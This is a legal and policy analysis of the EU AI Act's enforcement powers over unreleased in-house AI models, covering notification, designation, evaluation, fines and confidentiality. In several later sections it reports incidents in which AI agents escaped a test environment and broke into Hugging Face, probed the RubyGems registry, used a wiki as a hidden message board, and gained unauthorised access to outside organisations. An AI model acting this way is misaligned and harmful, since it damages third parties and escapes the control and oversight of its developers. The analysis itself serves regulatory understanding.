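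The panel would struggle to learn enough about Run A to send an alert. An alert must describe the relevant facts and name the provider's point of contact, but the panel cannot inspect a company. It would have to rely on outside signs, such as a new data centre, a research paper or an employee's remarks. A cluster of 20,000 chips could just as well be serving customers or training several small models. The panel can ask the Commission to request information on its behalf, but only from a provider.

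The Commission can also question providers on its own initiative. *Article 91* of the Act allows it to request the documentation that a provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, or any additional information it needs to assess the provider's compliance with the Act. If the company behind Run A sells an older chatbot in the Union, the Commission could ask whether it has trained, or plans to train, any other model with more than 10^25 FLOP, and what it intends to do with that model. The Commission has the better argument for being allowed to ask this, although the company might object that the Article refers to "the general-purpose AI model concerned", which would be the chatbot. The Article covers compliance with the whole Act, including the duty to notify, and the Commission cannot check compliance with that duty without asking about models it does not know about.

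Such a request could cover models that the duty to notify does not. A company that reads the duty narrowly may keep silent about an in-house model. But if the Commission asks about the model, it can fine the company for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, even if the company never had to notify it. A company with no model on the Union market could still refuse to answer, arguing that it is not a provider. On the intent reading, it would be a provider if it planned a release, but the Commission would be asking because it does not know whether the company planned one.

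Employees are probably a better source than the panel. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, anyone may file a complaint about a suspected infringement, while the whistleblower tool is for people who work with providers. The reporting channel is of little use here, because no other company builds on the Run A model.

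An engineer who worked on the training run would know its size, its dates and perhaps its purpose. According to EU Reporter, the whistleblower tool has an anonymous inbox, and since 2 August 2026 the EU's Whistleblower Directive has protected people from retaliation for reporting infringements of the AI Act. An engineer in California might reasonably doubt how much the directive would protect them from an American employer.

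Failing that, the Commission may have to wait for an incident to become public. In September 2026, independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, four months earlier. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm claims that they had tried to exploit security flaws, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Such an incident can show that a company has a capable system, but not how much compute the company used to train the model or whether it plans to release it.

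### Designating the model

The last sentence of Article 52(1) lets the Commission designate a model "presenting systemic risks" that nobody has notified. Article 52(4) also lets it designate a model on the basis of Annex XIII. Neither provision mentions the market, so as worded, both would let the Commission designate a model that exists only on its developer's servers.

Designating the Run A model would add little to the company's duties, because the model enters the systemic-risk class when it passes 10^25 FLOP, whether or not the Commission knows about it. But a formal decision would settle the Commission's position, let the company challenge it in court and put the model within the scope of the public list.

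Designation matters more for an in-house model that is as capable as the leading models but was trained with, say, 9 × 10^24 FLOP. On the Commission's reading, its developer has no duty to notify, so only designation would bring it into the class in practice. Of the seven criteria in Annex XIII, five concern the model itself: its parameters, data, compute, types of input and output, and measured capabilities. The other two concern its reach in the Union and its number of registered users. An unreleased model would have no such reach or users, but the Commission could still rely on the other five criteria.

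The choice of paragraph affects the company's rights because, under the European Commission's text, a company can request reassessment only after a designation under Article 52(4). The Commission could avoid an argument about fairness by using paragraph 4 in both cases.

Designating a model does not make anyone its provider. If the company has never placed the Run A model on the market and never meant to, the Commission could designate the model and find that nobody owes the resulting duties.

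### Testing the model and ordering changes

Evaluation is the power best suited to an unreleased model. Under the European Commission's *Article 92* text, the AI Office may evaluate a model after consulting the AI Board, either to assess compliance when the answers to an information request are insufficient or to investigate systemic risks at Union level. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. A company can provide this access without releasing the model. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. The Article does not expressly confirm this, but its grounds for an evaluation do not rule it out.

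Before requesting access, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal testing and safeguards. For a shelved model, this dialogue could be more useful than the evaluation. The provider would already have months of test results, which the Code does not require it to send if it never releases the model.

The company could prevent an evaluation by deleting the model's weights. Deleting them would remove most of the danger, but also most of the evidence of what the model could do.

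Ordering changes is harder. The European Commission's *Article 93* page sets out three kinds of measure that the Commission may request from providers:

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54;
- mitigation measures, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at Union level;
- restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it.

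The first item does not include Article 52, so the Commission cannot use it to order a company to file a missing notification. It does not include Article 55 either, so to make a company protect the Run A model better against theft, the Commission would first have to evaluate the model and then request mitigation.

A recall or withdrawal would change nothing for a model that only the developer's staff can use, because both measures are for models that have left the company. For AI systems, the Act defines a recall as getting a system back from those who use it, or disabling it, and a withdrawal as keeping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. It doesn't define the terms separately for models, but their ordinary meanings are much the same.

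The Commission might be able to restrict a model's availability before the model is released. If the company planned to release the Run A model in October and an evaluation in August went badly, the Commission could try to block the launch. The wording allows this because something can be restricted before it begins. The restriction would not stop the company's own engineers from using the model, unless that use counted as making the model available on the market.

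Mitigation is therefore the only measure that clearly fits a model kept in-house. The Article does not limit what the Commission may request as mitigation, so the Commission could presumably ask for better security, closer monitoring of internal use or an end to the riskiest uses. The company could also offer such steps in a structured dialogue, and the Commission could make them binding. If the model is shelved, a suitable commitment would be to keep it in storage and warn the AI Office before using it again.

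### Fining the company

The Commission may fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives four grounds: infringing the Act, failing to answer a request for information properly, failing to carry out a requested measure, and refusing access for an evaluation. The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently. Missing the notification deadline would fall under the first ground.

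The maximum fine depends on the company's turnover, not the model's revenue, so it is the same for a company's unreleased model as for its most popular one. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. For any company with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million. Run A uses 20,000 chips for 1,250 hours, or 25 million chip-hours. If each chip-hour cost €2, the run would cost €50 million, so for a young company with little revenue the maximum fine would be less than a third of the cost of training.

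A company that did not notify the Commission of an in-house model would have a good defence on the first ground, because the Commission would have to show that the duty to notify covered the model. The legal uncertainty would also make it harder to call the omission negligent, at least until the Commission publishes a clear position or a court decides a case. The other grounds are easier to prove. If the company also sells a chatbot in the Union and falsely denies having trained another large model, the Commission mainly has to show that the answer was wrong.

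Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings with the company and give it a chance to respond. In setting the amount, the Commission considers the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and any commitments the company has made under the Code. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The unit that would use these powers had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The AI Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, and it can call on outside experts. A Commission official told Tech Policy Press that the Office intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with providers.

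A team this small has to choose its cases. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told Euronews (2026) that the Commission should not spend all its enforcement resources on cyber-offence and loss of control, and that headlines should not drive its work. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists both risks, along with harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Manipulation and most threats to rights require contact with the public, whereas a model can be stolen or escape control before release. If the AI Office spread its efforts more evenly, as Lazaro Cabrera recommends, it would probably spend less time on unreleased models.

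The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described them in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protect their models and physical infrastructure, including against theft by people or by AI. The Commission also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies, including some that had not published a summary of their training data.

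Virkkunen did not name the recipients, but said the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close contact with them. The safety questions are relevant to unreleased models mainly because these models could be stolen, and a thief may well prefer a model that nobody can buy. None of the published accounts mentions a question about unreleased models or missing notifications.

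The Commission became more outspoken in September, after several incidents involving OpenAI's agents became public. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that providers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, calls this the first time the Commission had publicly mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents. Threatening a recall has little effect when the model was never released.

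Regnier also warned that incident reports are "not just a tick-box". A week later, a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on RubyGems, although the AI Office was in contact with the company about it. Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported another case, in which its agents used a German-language wiki as a message board. Euractiv wrote that it had not, but Cornelißen and The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* both cite the Commission as confirming that it had. The Commission receives these reports, so its confirmation is the better evidence.

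### The break-in at Hugging Face

The clearest test of the Act's reach came in July 2026, shortly before the Commission gained its powers. OpenAI was evaluating the cybersecurity abilities of AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The agents left their test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its agents had caused it.

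The agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). The Next Web reports that OpenAI has attributed the break-in mainly to the second, which it described as an internal research model that it never released.

#### Were the models on the Union market?

Sol was OpenAI's flagship at the time, so it was very probably on sale in the EU. The Commission has not confirmed this. When journalists asked in September which model versions were available in the EU, it declined to answer, according to Cornelißen, who cites the German news site heise.

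The research model could count as being on the Union market even though it had no customers. It would if it came from the same large pre-training run as a model that OpenAI sells in the Union. OpenAI's own use of the model might also have placed it on the market, and the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) excludes systemic-risk models from the exception for purely internal processes. OpenAI does not appear to have published enough about the model's training or use to decide either point.

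OpenAI's best argument is the exemption for research, testing and development in Article 2(8). MLex (2026) reported in September that lawmakers and legal experts were debating whether the exemption covers a model that escapes. The exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, but OpenAI had set up a contained test and did not choose to run it on Hugging Face's servers. But breaking into another company's systems is not testing in any ordinary sense. The most sensible reading is that the exemption covered the evaluation until the agents got out, but not what they did to Hugging Face. On that reading, OpenAI would lose one of its defences, but it still would not be the provider of the research model, because the model would not have been placed on the market.

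#### Did OpenAI owe the Commission a report?

Providers of systemic-risk models must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes the Act's definition, which covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads to:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
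- an infringement of Union law protecting fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The break-in does not clearly fit any of these. Nobody died, and a platform for sharing models is not obviously critical infrastructure. It comes closest to harm to property and, if the agents reached personal data, an infringement of fundamental rights. The Commission and the Code use a broader definition that includes serious cybersecurity breaches, which signatories such as OpenAI have five days to report.

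Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, concludes that OpenAI had to report this incident but that companies may not have to report future ones. Sol's involvement supports that conclusion. If Sol was on the Union market, OpenAI, as its provider, had to report a serious incident involving it. If the research model had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that Article 55 did not apply to that model, a gap The Next Web identifies. The duty to report may therefore have depended on which models OpenAI happened to include in its test, although the damage to Hugging Face would have been the same.

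OpenAI reported the break-in to the AI Office, but companies can report as a precaution, so this does not show that it accepted a duty to do so. In its account of the Commission's reporting template, act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* points out that filing is not an admission of wrongdoing either.

#### What Benifei and the Commission said

Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur for the AI Act, reportedly complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post and called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively. His complaint could be consistent with OpenAI's report to the Office, because the published accounts do not say when OpenAI made that report. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, told Tech Policy Press that Europe's response had been "silence".

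On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office had sent both companies requests for information because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The requests concerned the Hugging Face break-in and an incident in which a recent Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Virkkunen said the Commission was ready "to take all necessary steps" to make companies follow the Act. Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies, as Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026) also reports.

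This is the first known enforcement step that concerns an unreleased model. It tests the Commission's powers only partly, because OpenAI could hardly claim that it was not a provider. It sells other models, and one of them was involved in the break-in. As of early December 2026, no designation, evaluation, ordered measure or fine in either case appears to be public.

No published source shows whether OpenAI had notified the Commission of the research model under Article 52. If the model was above the compute threshold and OpenAI trained it with a view to release, the Commission should have known about it long before July. If OpenAI only wanted it for research, it had no duty to notify under the intent reading, and the Commission may have first learned of the model from the break-in.

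### The list of systemic-risk models

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list that would let the public answer part of that question, subject to the protection of confidential business information. The Article sets no date for the first version. News coverage of enforcement up to early December 2026 does not mention a published list, which suggests but does not prove that none existed by then.

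The Article covers every model in the class, so on a literal reading the list should include unreleased models. If the company behind Run A had notified the Commission of its model in February 2027, the model would qualify for the list when it passed 10^25 FLOP on 15 March, more than six months before its planned release. The company would object that the existence of an unannounced product is confidential business information, and the Commission would probably agree.

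The objection is much weaker after release, when everyone knows that the model exists. It is also weaker for a shelved model than for one awaiting launch, because there is no launch to spoil, but the company may still want to hide a failure or an abandoned line of research. The Article does not specify when the Commission may remove a model from the list, whether shelving is a reason to leave it off, or what an entry must contain. The Commission could therefore list a model without its compute figure, or perhaps without its name.

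### Confidentiality and requests for documents

Article 78 (full text at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the Commission and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets (including source code), investigations, legal proceedings, and public and national security. The Commission may collect only strictly necessary data and must delete it once it no longer needs it. If the company behind Run A notifies its model and then shelves it, the company could ask the AI Office to delete the notification. The Office could reply that it still needs the information for as long as the weights exist.

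The Article's confidentiality rules do not stop authorities from exchanging information with each other or issuing warnings, so the Commission could alert other governments or the public to a danger it discovered in an unreleased model. It can also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have signed suitable confidentiality agreements. A company can still publish its own notification.

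Any EU citizen or resident can ask the Commission for documents under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's law on access to documents, without giving a reason. But the Commission must refuse if disclosure would undermine public security. It must also refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest justifies disclosure. All three grounds could apply to a notification of a powerful unreleased model.

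The EU courts have also let the Commission presume that whole files in competition and state-aid cases are confidential, without examining each document. The Commission would have reason to claim the same presumption for AI investigations. An applicant who is refused access can ask the Commission to reconsider, then go to the General Court or complain to the European Ombudsman, but this can take years, and the model may be obsolete by then.

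An applicant must also describe the documents precisely enough for the Commission to find them, which is difficult if nobody outside the company has heard of the model. Requesting every notification since August 2025 would avoid this problem. The Commission would probably redact the names and compute figures, so the number of redacted pages might be the most informative part of the reply.

### Arguments for secrecy and for disclosure

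Confidentiality helps the Commission obtain information. *Recital 167* of the AI Act gives its purpose as "trustful and constructive cooperation". This matters especially for unreleased models, because a company unsure whether it must notify is more likely to do so as a precaution if the filing will stay confidential.

Publication could also do direct harm. If a compute figure filed before training were published, competitors could learn how large a company's next model will be and roughly when to expect it. Thieves could use an entry for a dangerous model that its developer has withheld to identify which company to attack.

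The main argument for disclosure is that outsiders cannot notice when a model is missing from a secret list. If the list were public, an engineer who worked on Run A could check it and, if the model was not there, report the omission through the whistleblower tool. Security researchers and members of the scientific panel could make similar checks, which would help the AI Office's evaluation unit, which has 36 people. Disclosure would also let Parliament judge the Commission's work. Benifei could criticise how the EU learned of the Hugging Face break-in, but could not tell from public sources whether the Commission had known about the research model beforehand and done nothing.

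These arguments are partly compatible, because the case for secrecy concerns names, dates and compute figures, not the number of notified models that remain unreleased. The Commission could publish that number every six months, and competitors and thieves would learn almost nothing from it unless there were only one or two such models. It could also name released models at launch, and shelved models once publicly downloadable models outperform them. By then, a thief would have little reason to steal the weights, and competitors would learn little about the company's current plans from the compute figure.
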